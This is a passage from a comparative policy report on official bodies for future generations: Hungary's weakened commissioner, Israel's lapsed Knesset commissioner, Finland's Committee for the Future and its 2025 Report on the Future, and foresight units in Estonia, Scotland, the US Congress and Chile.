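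Fülöp told Lotherington of an attempt to "totally eradicate" his office, and credited hundreds of campaign groups, religious organisations and some political forces with saving the deputy's post. Some support also came from abroad. The Foundation for Democracy and Sustainable Development's *Save the world's only Commissioner for Future Generations* (2011) describes a letter signed by eighteen members of the Alliance for Future Generations and addressed to József Szájer, a Fidesz member of the European Parliament who helped to draft the constitution.

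The constitution's wording on future generations became stronger. It obliges the state and every person to preserve farmland, forests, drinking water and biodiversity for them, but the official responsible for defending these interests lost the power to act alone. The table draws on Fülöp's report, the Hungarian Helsinki Committee's *Assessment of the Activities and Independence of the Commissioner for Fundamental Rights* (2019), and *The Role of the Ombudsman*, in which the merged office, AJBH, describes the deputy's role.

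| | Commissioner, 2008 to 2011 | Deputy, since 2012 |
|---|---|---|
| Nomination | By the President | By the Commissioner for Fundamental Rights |
| Election | Two-thirds of parliament | Two-thirds of parliament |
| Investigations | Could open and run them | Can propose them and take part |
| Harmful decisions | Could suspend them | No such power in AJBH's description |
| Constitutional Court | Could petition it directly | Can propose that the Commissioner does |
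| Other courts | Could join cases or start them | Can initiate intervention in environmental cases against public authorities |
| Draft laws | Could comment and speak in parliament | Can monitor them and help to prepare non-binding proposals |

The 2011 law also gave the Commissioner an employer's powers over the deputy, except the power to start or end the deputy's term. László Majtényi, a former data protection commissioner quoted by the Hungarian Helsinki Committee, called the deputies "subordinates". Fülöp resigned in 2012.

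Access to the Constitutional Court mattered more after the merger. Until 2012 almost anyone in Hungary could ask the court to review a law. The new constitution limited this right to the government, a quarter of the members of parliament and a few senior officials, including the Commissioner. The deputy therefore lost direct access at the same time as campaign groups did.

### The deputy since 2012

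Marcel Szabó became deputy in October 2012 and left in 2016 to join the Constitutional Court. Daily News Hungary's *Environmental lawyer Bandi elected as green ombudsman* reports that parliament chose his successor, Gyula Bándi, by 178 votes to 5. Bándi won a second six-year term in December 2022, according to AJBH's *Dr. Gyula Bándi re-elected as Deputy-Commissioner for Future Generations* (2022). Choosing a deputy has evidently been much less contentious than choosing Fülöp was, perhaps because the deputy has much less power.

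How much the deputy can achieve depends a lot on the Commissioner. Máté Szabó, who held the senior post when the offices merged, asked the Constitutional Court to review laws 24 times in 2012 and 13 times in 2013. His successor, László Székely, did so only six times between 2014 and 2018, and never in the last two of those years. Both men worked under the same rules, so the drop reflects how Székely used the office.

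The deputy's work has still had some value. In 2019 Bándi and Székely jointly asked the court to strike down parts of a forestry law that allowed tree felling in protected areas. The Hungarian Helsinki Committee judged Székely's record inadequate on several politically sensitive subjects but adequate on environmental rights. This suggests that a weak deputy can still be useful when the government cares little about the outcome, or when the Commissioner is willing to help.

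Bándi has mostly worked through opinions and public statements. In June 2025 the Constitutional Court annulled part of Hungary's Climate Act and held that the constitution's protection of natural resources covers the climate. Bándi publicised this reasoning in AJBH's *A jövő nemzedékek szószólójának közleménye az Alkotmánybíróság klímatörvénnyel kapcsolatos 5/2025. (VI. 30.)*. He was still in office that December, when he issued a statement on the importance of urban soil in AJBH's *A jövő nemzedékek szószólójának közleménye a talaj világnapja alkalmából* (2025).

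A change of government in 2026 has made the post's future uncertain. Telex's *Incoming Hungarian justice minister promises to re-establish rule of law* (2026) reports that in May the nominee for justice minister was asked how the new Tisza government would remove the President and the heads of other constitutional bodies. A constitutional amendment in July, the Országgyűlés' *Magyarország Alaptörvényének tizenhetedik módosítása* (2026), ended the President's term and stated that parliament would write a new constitution after wide consultation.

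Whoever writes it will have to decide whether future generations should again have an independent commissioner. The senior office, the Commissioner for Fundamental Rights, has a poor reputation among human rights groups. In August the Hungarian Helsinki Committee (Magyar Helsinki Bizottság, 2026) listed the Commissioner among officials who had failed to act as a counterweight to the previous government. This criticism is an argument for separating the deputy from the Commissioner, but it could also lead to another reorganisation in which future generations get little attention.

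### Israel's commissioner and the power to delay

Israel's commissioner worked inside parliament. Tommy Lapid, leader of the secular Shinui party, championed the amendment that created the post in 2001. Shlomo Shoham, a retired judge, held it for a single five-year term.

As commissioner, Shoham could see bills before the Knesset voted on them and decide which ones mattered to future generations. His remit covered subjects such as the environment, health, education and the economy, but not defence or foreign affairs. He could demand information from public bodies, and Knesset committees had to give him reasonable time to prepare an opinion.

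The right to ask for time could work rather like a veto. Governments often need to pass a bill by a certain date, and in Israel the Knesset automatically dissolves if it fails to pass a budget in time. If a minister thought the commissioner might ask for time, the minister might accept a change to a bill to avoid a delay of several weeks, even before the commissioner had made a request.

This also makes the power's effects hard to measure, because private concessions leave little trace. Shoham's office gave opinions on bills and produced longer studies, but its record is less useful than Hungary's for judging influence. Anyone can follow the Tubes dispute from a complaint to a court ruling, whereas a bill that changed after a conversation with Shoham might have changed anyway.

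When Shoham's term ended in 2006, the Knesset left the post vacant for four years and then repealed the law. The usual explanation is that members thought the office cost too much and had too much authority to interfere in their work.

### Why the two offices lost their powers

Hungary's new majority also weakened or removed commissioners who were less able to obstruct decisions, which suggests that getting rid of an obstructive office was not its main aim. The power to suspend decisions was new to the future generations commissioner, yet the minorities commissioner became a deputy on the same day and under the same restrictions. The data protection commissioner, András Jóri, lost his post entirely. In 2014 the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that Hungary had broken EU law by ending his term early.

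This pattern fits a wider centralisation of power much better. In *Analysis of the Performance of the Hungarian Ombudsman Related to Children's Rights*, Lux concludes that, in hindsight, the merger was clearly part of the government's centralising efforts, though she acknowledges that many European countries have a single ombudsman and that mergers can save money. The same majority had also stripped Hungary's fiscal council of its staff and ended the public's general right to challenge laws in the Constitutional Court.

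Obstruction may still have played some part. Fülöp's claim that somebody tried to eradicate his office suggests particular hostility towards it, although he is not a neutral witness. The new majority could also have merged the offices and kept the power to suspend harmful decisions. But the clashes in Fülöp's first report were with the government that Fidesz defeated in 2010, so if obstruction was a motive, Fidesz would have been acting mainly on what it expected the office to do to its own projects.

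The office became easier to weaken as it lost political allies. Sólyom's presidency ended in 2010, and two of the five parties that had agreed to create the office lost all their seats in that year's election. Public support remained, and if Fülöp is right, it saved the deputy's post. But it did not protect the office's powers, probably because the government had two-thirds of the seats and did not need anyone else's votes.

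Centralisation does not explain what happened in Israel. The Knesset dropped one small office and kept stronger watchdogs, including the State Comptroller, who audits the government and handles public complaints. The two remaining explanations, resentment of the commissioner's powers and a lack of political backers, are hard to separate because both would lead to the same result. Lapid left politics in 2006 and Shinui lost all its seats in that year's election, so the office lost its main champions just as it needed a new commissioner.

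Indifference explains the four-year vacancy at least as well as anger does. Knesset members who found the office intolerable could have repealed the law in 2006, but leaving the post empty had the same effect without a public argument, so the delay doesn't rule out resentment. The best evidence would be records of what members said in private about a successor, particularly whether the objections came from those whose bills Shoham had delayed. The case for resentment would be much stronger if Shinui had kept its seats and the Knesset had still refused to appoint anyone.

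My is not available to settle that, and the public explanation should carry only limited weight.

### How much two cases can show

Rose's data allow a rough check of the claim that strong powers provoke abolition. Nine of the 25 bodies he studied no longer exist, including the two with the greatest formal capacity. If strength made no difference, the chance that both of these would be among the nine is about 12 per cent. This evidence is suggestive at most, especially since people proposed the explanation after seeing which offices had gone.

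There is no good reason to exclude the four weakest bodies, all of which have also disappeared. Excluding them makes the comparison look stronger, because only three of the remaining 19 disappeared, compared with both of the strong ones. Hungary is also a doubtful example, and without it the claim rests on Israel alone.

The claim is also plainly wrong as a general rule. Courts and regulators often block governments and survive. The Welsh Language Commissioner has stronger powers than the Future Generations Commissioner and still exists. These bodies usually have something the Israeli office lacked, such as a large group of people who would notice their absence, or a function the state cannot easily do without.

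A narrower and more believable claim is that a new office is fragile if it can obstruct the people who decide whether it continues and nobody powerful would miss it. Shoham's position fits this description well. He could delay the Knesset's work, and his office would end if the Knesset did nothing.

Israel's commissioner belonged to parliament, and parliament still let the post lapse. This matters for the proposal that the Senedd, rather than ministers, should appoint and fund the Welsh commissioner. A rule that the outgoing commissioner stays until a successor takes over would give some protection, because members would have to vote to abolish the office.

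## Finland: a permanent parliamentary committee without power over laws

Finland's Committee for the Future has existed since 1993, more than three times as long as the Hungarian and Israeli commissioners combined. It is a standing committee of parliament, the Eduskunta, made up of ordinary members of parliament. It receives no bills, so it cannot change or delay any. Its main task is to write parliament's response to the Report on the Future, which the government presents once each four-year term.

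### From temporary experiment to permanent committee

A severe recession caught Finland unprepared in the early 1990s, after the collapse of the Soviet bloc, and parliament broadly supported making the government look further ahead. Koskimaa and Raunio (2020), in *Encouraging a longer time horizon*, give much of the credit for the committee to two members of parliament from Helsinki University of Technology, Eero Paloheimo of the Greens and Martti Tiuri of the conservative National Coalition, who lobbied until they had a cross-party majority for it. The idea of a parliamentary body for the future had first come from a citizens' initiative.

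The committee was temporary at first and had opponents throughout the 1990s. Koskimaa and Raunio, drawing on earlier studies by David Arter and Jonathan Boston, describe two objections. Many members thought the existing committees could plan for the long term while examining bills. Others rejected a permanent committee that had no part in making laws or budgets. These critics considered the committee useless, whereas Israel's commissioner was criticized for interfering too much. Most members came to see the first reports as a success, and parliament made the committee permanent in 2000.

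### An agenda of its own

The committee has 17 members and four clerks, about as many as most other standing committees. Parties hold its seats in proportion to their strength in parliament. The committee's counterpart in government is the prime minister, so in principle its advice can reach the head of government.

The committee also gives other committees its comments on the budget. It assesses new technology for parliament and has ranked the technologies likely to matter most. Since 2018 it has answered the government's reports on Agenda 2030, the UN's programme for sustainable development. Otherwise its members choose their own subjects, which have ranged from nanotechnology to municipal democracy. They study these with outside experts and publish reports that can run to more than 100 pages.

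Koskimaa and Raunio (2024) found that these reports rarely make explicit political recommendations. This helps members of different parties agree on a text, but it makes the committee's influence harder to check, because there are few recommendations to compare with what the government later does.

According to the 2020 study, the committee will probably split between government and opposition, as other committees do, if it takes up contested subjects such as immigration. If it sticks to safer subjects, it can keep its cooperative style but may become "a harmless, hardly noticed organ".

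### How the ministries wrote the scenarios to 2045

Work on the latest Report on the Future began in the ministries. The Prime Minister's Office coordinates it and every ministry takes part, according to *Tulevaisuusselonteon I osa* (Höijer, 2026), a presentation by the environment ministry's research director. In 2024 the ministries published an analysis of almost 500 pages on 26 "drivers of change", including uneven population change, faster global warming and deepening division in the United States.

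The report followed in 2025. It covers 14 major uncertainties and describes four possible paths for each. Russia in 2045, for example, might still have a leader like Putin, or it might be democratising, fascist or dominated by its regions. The ministries then combined these paths into four scenarios for the world. In the first, countries cooperate. In the others, technology giants hold much of the power, the world divides into blocs, or the whole system starts to break down. The report also lists possible surprises, or "wild cards", such as the break-up of Russia and an ice age in Europe.

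The scenarios are not forecasts, since the government assigns them no probabilities and does not expect any of them to come true as written. One chapter of the report lists measures that Finland should take whichever scenario turns out to be closest to what happens. The Committee for the Future considers this chapter one of the report's main results, and several other committees also concentrated on it.

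The chapter offers a sensible way to plan without probabilities, but it gives a finance minister little help in deciding which measures to pay for first, because measures that are useful in every future also tend to be uncontroversial. Those the defence committee picked out include a strong national defence within NATO, secure supplies, research and cybersecurity. Most Finnish governments would presumably support all of these without reading a scenario.

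### Parliament's answer

Prime Minister Petteri Orpo presented the report to parliament, and Eduskunta's *Pöytäkirja PTK 99/2025 vp* (2025) records the proposal to send it to the Committee for the Future and let other committees comment by 1 March 2026. Seven of the sixteen committees that could comment did so. The finance committee, which handles the budget, did not. Comments were optional, so this may only mean that it was busy, but it is not a good sign for advice whose main weakness is a poor link to spending.

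The Committee for the Future (Tulevaisuusvaliokunta) held two rounds of hearings. In autumn 2025 it asked experts how good the report was, and in spring 2026 it heard evidence on seven themes, including AI, the Arctic and the long-term effects of ecological crisis. It adopted its response, *Valiokunnan mietintö TuVM 1/2026 vp* (2026), on 22 April. Members from eight parties took part in the decision, and the response carries no dissenting opinion, although the committee's chair, Anna Kontula, belongs to the opposition Left Alliance.

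On 27 May parliament adopted the position the committee had proposed. Eduskunta's *Eduskunnan kirjelmä EK 25/2026 vp* (2026), the official letter recording the decision, lists eight things parliament "requires" of the government. The letter gives no vote count.

Most of the eight demands are so broad that it would be hard to show a government had ignored them. Examples include preparing better for the changes AI will bring, securing Finland's competitiveness, and promoting the participation of children and young people. The letter sets no deadlines or penalties for these. The first demand is much more specific, because it sets out when in the term the government should finish each part of the Report on the Future.

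The last and most ambitious demand is for a law on responsibility between generations, which parliament required the government to promote. In the debate, recorded in Eduskunta's *Punkt i protokollet PR 56/2026 rd* (2026), Orpo called such a law at least worth investigating and suggested that a study could be the first step. A study would be a reasonable start, since nobody has settled what the law would oblige anyone to do, but it would also let the government put off the decision. The committee's deputy chair, Timo Harakka, told parliament that all the party groups on the committee were drafting a bill of their own together.

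Only some of the criticisms that the committee heard about the report made it into parliament's demands.

| Criticism from the hearings | What the committee concluded | Among the eight demands? |
|---|---|---|
| The scenarios have no probabilities | Systematic estimates would make the report more useful | No |
| Foresight has weak links to budgets | The government should make more use of the report in planning and decisions | Only indirectly, through new timing |
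| The effect of the public dialogues is unclear | Citizens' groups should help to assess the report | Yes |
| Changes within Finland, such as ageing, get little attention | These may get too little attention | No |

### What governments did with earlier demands

Parliament's previous resolution dates from 2022, so there has been time to see what followed. Experts told the committee that the government had responded well to parliament's requests about the report itself. The ministries wrote the first part together, included scenarios and built on the previous analysis. The Erätauko Foundation and its partners also organised 40 public dialogues for the report, though the experts could not tell how these had affected the scenarios.

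The same resolution called for the government to improve its assessment of how new laws would affect the next generations. In its 2025 report, the government still listed a fuller assessment of this kind among the things Finland needs to do. Meanwhile, the committee had begun asking for a law.

So the government followed advice about how to write the report more readily than advice about how to write laws. This is to be expected, since advice about the report mostly changes the work of a few civil servants, while advice about laws could slow down or embarrass every minister with a bill to pass. The Welsh Government's plan for applying its own Act better was a similar change in procedure.

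### One more sentence in three hundred

The best quantitative evidence about the committee comes from what its members say in parliament. *A More Future-Oriented Legislature* (Hanretty and Koskimaa, 2025) measured how much the same members of parliament talked about the future before, during and after their time on the committee, in debates open to the whole parliament. Membership had a statistically significant but modest effect, with committee members producing roughly one more future-focused sentence in every 300 than non-members.

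Harakka's speech in the May debate lasted about five minutes and had about 30 sentences. At that length, membership would add one sentence about the future for every ten speeches, or 300 sentences.

The method has two advantages over asking politicians what they think of the committee. Members did not know their speeches would be measured this way, so they had no reason to adjust them. Following the same people over time also helps with the problem that future-minded members probably seek out the committee. Party leaders try to give members the seats they ask for, so a simple comparison of committee members with everyone else would mostly reflect who had volunteered. This does not fully solve the problem, because someone who had recently become interested in climate change might ask for a seat and start giving speeches on the subject at the same time, and would have given those speeches anyway.

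The result would be more impressive if the extra sentences came in debates on taxes or hospitals, because members can hardly avoid mentioning the future when parliament debates the Report on the Future.

The study is only weak evidence about policy. Finnish parties have strong discipline, so a member can talk more about 2045 and still vote as before. But much of the serious negotiation takes place in closed committee meetings, and a count of plenary sentences would miss any influence there. The effect is also limited to the 17 of 200 members who sit on the committee at any one time. Koskimaa and Raunio suggest that people may take what they learn on the committee into later posts, which could matter much more if some of them became ministers. Comparing current members with non-members cannot show whether this happens.

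Still, these politicians met experts on the future for years, often on subjects they had chosen themselves, and the meetings barely changed how they spoke in public. An effect this small should lower expectations for any adviser that relies on exposure alone.

### What insiders say

Interviews, mostly with people close to the committee, give a more favourable picture. For their 2020 study, Koskimaa and Raunio interviewed 14 people in 2019: six current or former members or chairs of the committee, seven senior parliamentary officials, and only one person from the Prime Minister's Office. This is a good group to ask about how the committee works, but not about whether ministers use its advice. Koskimaa and Raunio conclude that the committee's independence helps it raise long-term issues, while its position outside ordinary lawmaking limits its effect on policy.

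The 2024 study found that the relevant ministries generally think well of the committee's reports. The reports could therefore plausibly inspire government initiatives, and this might even be the main way the committee matters, but ministries can think well of a report without acting on it.

There is better evidence that the committee helped to build Finland's wider foresight network. Foresight work existed in Finland before 1993, but the committee gave researchers, companies and campaign groups regular contact with politicians of all parties. In 2005 these groups gained a formal place in a National Foresight Network. One interviewee contrasted this with Sweden, where foresight run by the government alone has been short-lived.

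Vesa Koskimaa worked on all three studies, so they are not fully independent. But the speech study uses completely different evidence, and its modest result fits the interviews fairly well.

Committee member Lotta Hamari, who chairs its steering group on children, young people and families, said in October 2026 that parliament publishes many good reports that often get little attention. The committee had just turned one of them, on children's digital lives, into an audiobook to try to reach new audiences, according to Demokraatti's *Eduskunnan tulevaisuusvaliokunta julkaisi äänikirjan lasten ja nuorten digiarjesta* (2026).

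### Probabilities and budgets

The experts who assessed the 2025 report rated it highly, calling it systematic, and thought it met the main standards for strategic foresight. But many found it too general. It did not clearly separate likely or unavoidable developments from unlikely but very damaging ones, and they told the committee that this made it hard to set priorities.

One of the committee's examples shows why. Finland has to prepare for fairly rapid warming, but also for severe cooling if the Atlantic currents that carry warm water north break down. Such cooling would almost end the growing of grain and other seed crops in central Finland. The two dangers require very different crops, buildings and energy supplies, and the government can't pay for full protection against both. How much it should spend on each depends partly on how likely each is, but the scenarios don't include probabilities.

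Kontula told parliament that the committee wanted a more systematic assessment of the probabilities and effects of the scenarios. It would be more useful to estimate the chance of particular events in a scenario, such as the Atlantic currents weakening by a specified amount by 2045, than the chance of the complete scenario. A detailed story about the whole world in 2045 is almost certain to be wrong somewhere, so a minister would learn very little from its overall probability. Estimates for particular events would turn part of the scenario into a forecast. They would also help with another gap the experts noticed, which is that nobody is clearly responsible for tracking whether the scenarios are coming true.

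AI-generated forecasts would seem to fit best here, since a respected official body has identified the lack of probabilities as a practical problem. But the committee left probabilities out of its demands to parliament, perhaps because it considered them a technical matter, so the next government has no specific instruction to provide any.

Better probabilities would not connect foresight to budgets either. Several ministries told the committee that they produce plenty of foresight but do not systematically link it to budgeting, allocating resources or cutting spending. Financial planning still relies heavily on past data. Leaders in some ministries do not require staff to use foresight, so staff easily set it aside for more urgent work. The government's own report is more positive and lists financial planning among the uses of its foresight material. Both accounts may be accurate, because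 a planner can consult a scenario without changing any figures.

The ministries also complained that staff spend so much time collecting information for foresight that they have little left to analyse it. AI could plausibly help with that. But a lack of time does not explain why financial planners look backwards, and making forecasts easier to produce could add to the material they already leave out.

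### Finishing the scenarios before an election

The committee's most practical proposal is about the timing of the government's report. The current government had been in office for about two years when its scenarios reached parliament. The coalition parties had already agreed on their programme, which sets most of a Finnish government's priorities. The second part of the report, on a theme the government chooses, was due in spring 2026, late in the term.

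Under the proposal, the ministries would finish the broad analysis and the scenarios about a year before each election. Parties could use them when writing their manifestos and negotiating a coalition. The new government would choose its theme during those negotiations and report on it early enough in the term to start the measures it proposes.

Orpo supported the change. He told parliament that a background paper like this would have been very valuable when he led the last coalition negotiations, and that it might also influence the parties' election aims. This is unusually direct evidence about agenda access, meaning the right to put a matter before decision-makers while they can still act on it, because the report is supposed to help the prime minister and he agreed that it would have been more useful to him earlier. But the change would mostly affect later governments, so he gave up little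 by supporting it.

The order would be better than the Welsh one, in which ministers set their objectives before the trends report is due. The analysis could still be out of date by the time a coalition negotiates. The committee noted that AI capabilities now change from month to month. By February 2026 the ministries were already updating their drivers of change, and under the new timetable they would have to keep doing so until the election.

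### Six debates in a whole term

The committee has little chance to put its other work before parliament. It can study any subject it likes, but it can't make parliament debate what it finds. In a memo of 2 June 2026, *Tulevaisuusvaliokunnan vireillepano-oikeus* (Tulevaisuusvaliokunta, 2026), the committee's secretariat counted only six occasions in a term when the plenary takes up the committee's business. These are the opening and closing debates on three government documents: the Agenda 2030 report and the two parts of the Report on the Future.

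The secretariat asked for a right of initiative, which would let the committee bring its own reports to the plenary. Two other committees have had this right since parliament created them, one in 2007 to audit the state's finances and the other in 2019 to oversee the intelligence services. Nobody had considered it for the Committee for the Future when it became permanent in 2000.

A legal memo written a few days earlier, *Asian vireilletulosta eduskunnassa, valiokunnan aloiteoikeus* (Manninen, 2026), explains what the right would add. Any committee can already ask a ministry for information on a subject in its field, and the Speaker's Council, which organises parliament's work, can allow a plenary debate on the reply. But parliament takes no decision after that debate. If a committee could submit its own report, parliament could vote on it and adopt the statements it proposes.

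To benefit from this right, the committee would have to make recommendations that parliament could adopt. Its own reports rarely contain any. When the intelligence committee gained the right, the Speaker's Council expected its reports to include clear positions addressed to the government. If the Committee for the Future took such positions, members from the governing parties would sometimes have to choose between their committee colleagues and their own ministers, which they have mostly avoided so far.

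The request moved quickly. On 16 June, the Speaker's Council authorised officials to draft a change to parliament's rules of procedure that would give the committee this right, according to the council's minutes (Puhemiesneuvosto, *Pöytäkirja PmNP 67/2026 vp*, 2026). Members of seven parties were present. Parliament still had to pass the change, but the council also approved a plan of sittings up to mid-March 2027, which left time to do so before the 2027 election.

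### Why it has lasted

The committee may have lasted so long because it threatens nobody. A government loses very little when the committee holds a good discussion about 2045. Committees that handle bills get rougher treatment. Suomenmaa's *Halla-ahon johtaman puhemiesneuvoston toiminnasta syntyi riita* (2026) reports that in September 2026 the governing parties moved some bills away from the social affairs and health committee, chaired by the Social Democrat Krista Kiuru. They could not have done this to Kontula's committee, which does not handle bills.

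But having little power does not ensure that an institution survives. The four bodies with the least formal power in Rose's study have all disappeared, although a stronger office replaced one of them. The Finnish committee had no more power over laws in the 1990s than it has now, and its future was in doubt then, partly because it had so little power. It survived because enough members of parliament had come to value it.

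The other explanation is that every party has a stake in the committee. Politicians from different parties created it, and Koskimaa and Raunio conclude that members of parliament continue to secure its survival. Israel's commissioner depended much more on one small party, and lost its main champions when that party lost all its seats. No single election could remove the Finnish committee's main supporters in this way, because the winning parties will also have members on it.

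Parliamentary rules also helped the committee survive. Finland's parliament routinely fills the seats on its standing committees after every election, so anyone who wanted to abolish this one would have to propose it openly and win the vote. Israel's parliament, by contrast, could end its commissioner's work by not appointing a successor.

Shared ownership therefore explains the committee's survival better than its harmlessness does. The two are connected, though, because eight parties can share a committee much more easily when it seldom forces them to disagree. Nobody knows how much conflict the arrangement could withstand. It would be tested the first time the committee used its right of initiative to bring the plenary a report that the government wanted to reject.

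## Foresight units in other parliaments

Finland's committee became the model for most later parliamentary bodies, but some parliaments hired researchers instead of relying on their own members. Estonia and South Korea each have a research institute attached to parliament. Scotland's parliament had a small think tank, and the US Congress had the Office of Technology Assessment from 1972 to 1995. An official AI forecaster would probably resemble these units more than the Finnish committee, because somebody would have to choose the questions, run the models and explain the results to politicians who had not taken part.

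### How a staffed unit differs from a committee

Members of a future committee usually pick their own subjects, and they can use what they learn when they vote or argue with their party. Researchers can't vote or speak in debates, so they depend on politicians to ask useful questions and read the answers.

Some committees can also require the government to reply. In Lithuania, ministries must report what they have done about the recommendations of parliament's Committee for the Future, according to the Inter-Parliamentary Union's *Proactive parliaments*. In May 2022 the committee adopted a resolution on energy independence with measures for three ministries. The energy ministry responded with a plan to make public facilities more energy-efficient by 2030, though it had other reasons to act, since Russia had invaded Ukraine that February.

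Staffed units tend to have weaker rights. The law on Estonia's institute does not oblige anyone to respond to its reports. South Korea's institute has no formal mandate to submit statements to parliamentary committees, according to the comparative study *Curtailing political short-termism in legislatures*. The table draws partly on the Inter-Parliamentary Union's *Future-focused research* (2025), which describes the Estonian, South Korean and British units.

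| Unit | Who influences its topics | Who oversees it | What happened to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estonia: Foresight Centre | Party groups, committees and others propose; a council of experts approves the plan | The council, with yearly reports to a parliamentary committee | Active since 2017 |
| South Korea: National Assembly Futures Institute | Committees give their opinions; the board approves the plan | Experts recommended by the parties, and the Speaker | Active since 2018 |
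| UK: Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology | Committees can request research; the board gives guidance | Members of both houses and outside experts | Temporary funding from 1989, permanent since 2001 |
| Scotland: Futures Forum | Its board | The body that runs parliament's administration | Founded in 2005, replaced by a service inside parliament |
| US: Office of Technology Assessment | Committees of Congress could request studies | Members of Congress from both parties | Lost its funding in 1995 |

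### Estonia's Foresight Centre

The Foresight Centre of Estonia's parliament, the Riigikogu, has its own law, the *Foresight Act* (2016). As first passed, the Act made the Centre part of parliament's administration but independent in its work, with a separate part of the budget.

A council of five experts approves the Centre's plan. The President, the Academy of Sciences, the university rectors' organisation and parliament's Economic Affairs Committee each appoint one member, and a business organisation that the committee selects appoints the fifth. Members of parliament and ministers may not sit on the council. No one may hire or dismiss the head of the Centre without the council's approval.

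Politicians can still influence the topics. Committees and party groups may propose studies if they give reasons, as may businesses and researchers. The Centre must coordinate the plan with the Economic Affairs Committee before the council votes on it. This seems a good compromise, because a party can request studies but can't easily block one that might embarrass it.

According to the parliament's chancellery, Riigikogu Kantselei, the Centre asked the party groups for ideas in late 2025, and the council then chose three subjects for 2026: violence in close relationships, economic competitiveness and lifelong learning. The competitiveness study forms part of a yearly report by an expert group attached to the Economic Affairs Committee, so at least that committee should read it closely. The Baltic Times' *Foresight Centre to Start Researching the Future of Older People* (2026) reports that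 the study of lifelong learning will describe trends and scenarios up to 2050 and is due in spring 2027.

The Centre produces a lot for a parliament of 101 members. In 2025 it published four main reports, 17 short ones and four further studies, on subjects such as the size of pensions in 2050 and the effect of an ageing population on the state's long-term finances. The chancellery's account of the year lists 927 items of media coverage and a survey in which about a third of Estonians had heard of the Centre, but it lists no law or government decision that changed as a result of the Centre's work.

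The groups that guide each project include members of parliament and meet four or five times a year. According to *Curtailing political short-termism in legislatures*, roughly a third of members took part, but only around 10 per cent took an active interest in the Centre's work. AI could help the Centre answer many more questions, but that would do little for its influence if most members are not reading the existing reports.

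The Centre's link to ministers is also weak. Sustainable Governance Indicators, a project that compares how countries are governed, calls it "implicit". The project adds that Estonian planning lags partly because successive governments have struggled to agree even on short-term goals. Better long-range advice would not resolve those disagreements.

Parliament could not paralyse the Centre's council by failing to appoint anyone, as Israel's parliament did with its commissioner, because council members whose terms end stay until a successor arrives. But a later parliament could abolish the Centre, just as the Act that created it abolished its predecessor, the Estonian Development Fund, which had done foresight for about ten years. The Centre's first 200,000 euros, for 2016, came out of money the government had planned for the fund.

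The Centre would also find it hard to defend itself by pointing to accurate predictions, because on principle it writes scenarios instead. *Views of future can influence decisions today* (2017), an article in the Riigikogu's journal, explains this approach.

### Scotland's Futures Forum

The Scottish Parliament set up its Futures Forum in 2005 as a company it owned. The company could seek grants and do consultancy, but by 2024 all of its income came from the Scottish Parliamentary Corporate Body, which manages the parliament's money, staff and buildings. The corporate body's *Review of Scotland's Futures Forum* (2024) says the company had "a very small staff". The Presiding Officer chaired the company's board, which included four members of parliament from different parties and four outside directors.

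The corporate body had little obligation to engage with what the Forum produced. In 2011 officials asked it to ratify work plans the board had already agreed (Scottish Parliamentary Corporate Body, *Scotland's Futures Forum*, 2011). In 2024 they invited it to "note" an annual report and accounts (Scottish Parliamentary Corporate Body, *Scotland's Future Forum Annual Report 2022-23*, 2024).

The Forum's best-documented effect is on how committees gathered evidence. Committees later invited some people who had attended its events to testify, and members used what they had heard there to question other witnesses. In April 2024 the Forum held a conference on housing and net zero with two committees that were about to examine the government's revised climate plan. This gave it good access to the committees' agenda, since members could still use what they learned. However, the account comes partly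 from the Forum's own office and doesn't mention any change to the plan.

The Forum seems to have closed for reasons other than the quality of its work. In December 2024 officials proposed a review of whether a think tank was still the best model. Two parliamentary researchers then collected the views of 28 people, including members, their staff, parliamentary officials and the Forum's current and former heads. According to the Scottish Parliamentary Corporate Body's *Review of Scotland's Futures Forum* (2025), all of them called futures thinking vital but did not suggest that it had to be done through the Forum. Some complained about the bureaucracy of running the Forum as a limited company.

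The Scottish Parliament's corporate body decided to dissolve the company behind Scotland's Futures Forum and create a futures service inside parliament. The Future Generations Commissioner for Wales cited the decision in May 2026. The Forum's announcement describes this as strengthening futures thinking, "not removing it". That may well be right, because Parliament already paid for everything and the company form therefore gave the Forum little financial independence.

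The new service could still be weaker if outside directors no longer help choose its programme. Participants in the review wanted a body that could challenge the government and raise questions without waiting for a request. Some wanted it to work more closely with committees, but others feared this would make it more reactive. Both groups have a point, because committees are more likely to read answers they asked for, but they mostly ask about the bills they are considering.

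### The Office of Technology Assessment

The US Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment in 1972 to inform its members about scientific innovations and the benefits and drawbacks of new technology. Committees could request studies, and its board had equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans. Its clearest effect on political decisions may have been abroad, where several European countries created similar offices in the 1980s. The European network of these offices now has 13 full members. Koskimaa and Raunio describe the offices as a first wave of future-oriented bodies in parliaments, before the committees inspired by Finland.

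Some of the American office's imitators outlasted it. Republicans won both chambers in 1994, and the new majority ended the office's funding the following year. *Curtailing political short-termism in legislatures* attributes the decision to budget savings and a perception that the office had become political.

The accusation of political bias concerns the quality of the work, but Congress could close the office by a budget vote without finding that its reports were wrong or slanted. Members of both parties tried to save the funding, but the office had too few defenders in the majority that controlled the budget.

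This case suggests that neutral procedures may not be enough to protect an AI forecaster. The office had a balanced board and took requests from congressional committees, but many members of Congress still came to see it as partisan. A record of scored forecasts would make it easier to test for bias, but it would help only if the people setting the budget cared about the result.

### Chile's committee and the science ministry

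The Chilean Senate's Committee on Future Challenges, Science, Technology and Innovation has had the clearest effect on a law. Unlike Finland's committee, it works on bills. It consists of five senators and is not a staffed unit. *Curtailing political short-termism in legislatures* dates it to 2012.

According to the Inter-Parliamentary Union, the committee played a key part in passing the 2018 law that created Chile's science ministry. The senators made sure the law included a council to present long-term national strategies and a body to coordinate science policy between ministries. The committee later examined a bill for an independent Agency for Strategic Futures. Aceituno adds that it brought newer subjects into legislation, including the protection of brain data.

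The Inter-Parliamentary Union represents parliaments and promotes committees like this one, so its account is probably generous. But the comparative study also credits the committee for the ministry, and the provisions on strategy and coordination are specific enough to be believable. An Estonian researcher could have recommended the same provisions but would have needed a politician to put them into the bill.

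The committee is also useful to people outside the Senate, because every year it organises a large public conference, Congreso Futuro, with the government and the Chilean Academy of Sciences. One person interviewed for the comparative study thought the committee had a narrow base compared with Finland's system. Still, a new majority that wanted to abolish the committee would probably have to justify the decision to Chile's scientists.

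### How the bodies spread

Koskimaa and Raunio (2022), in *Expanding anticipatory governance to legislatures*, used a global survey, official documents and interviews to trace how parliaments came to create foresight units. They found that the idea spread slowly and only recently, despite Finland's early start. The Finnish example and loose networks of like-minded people helped, but individual members of parliament mattered most.

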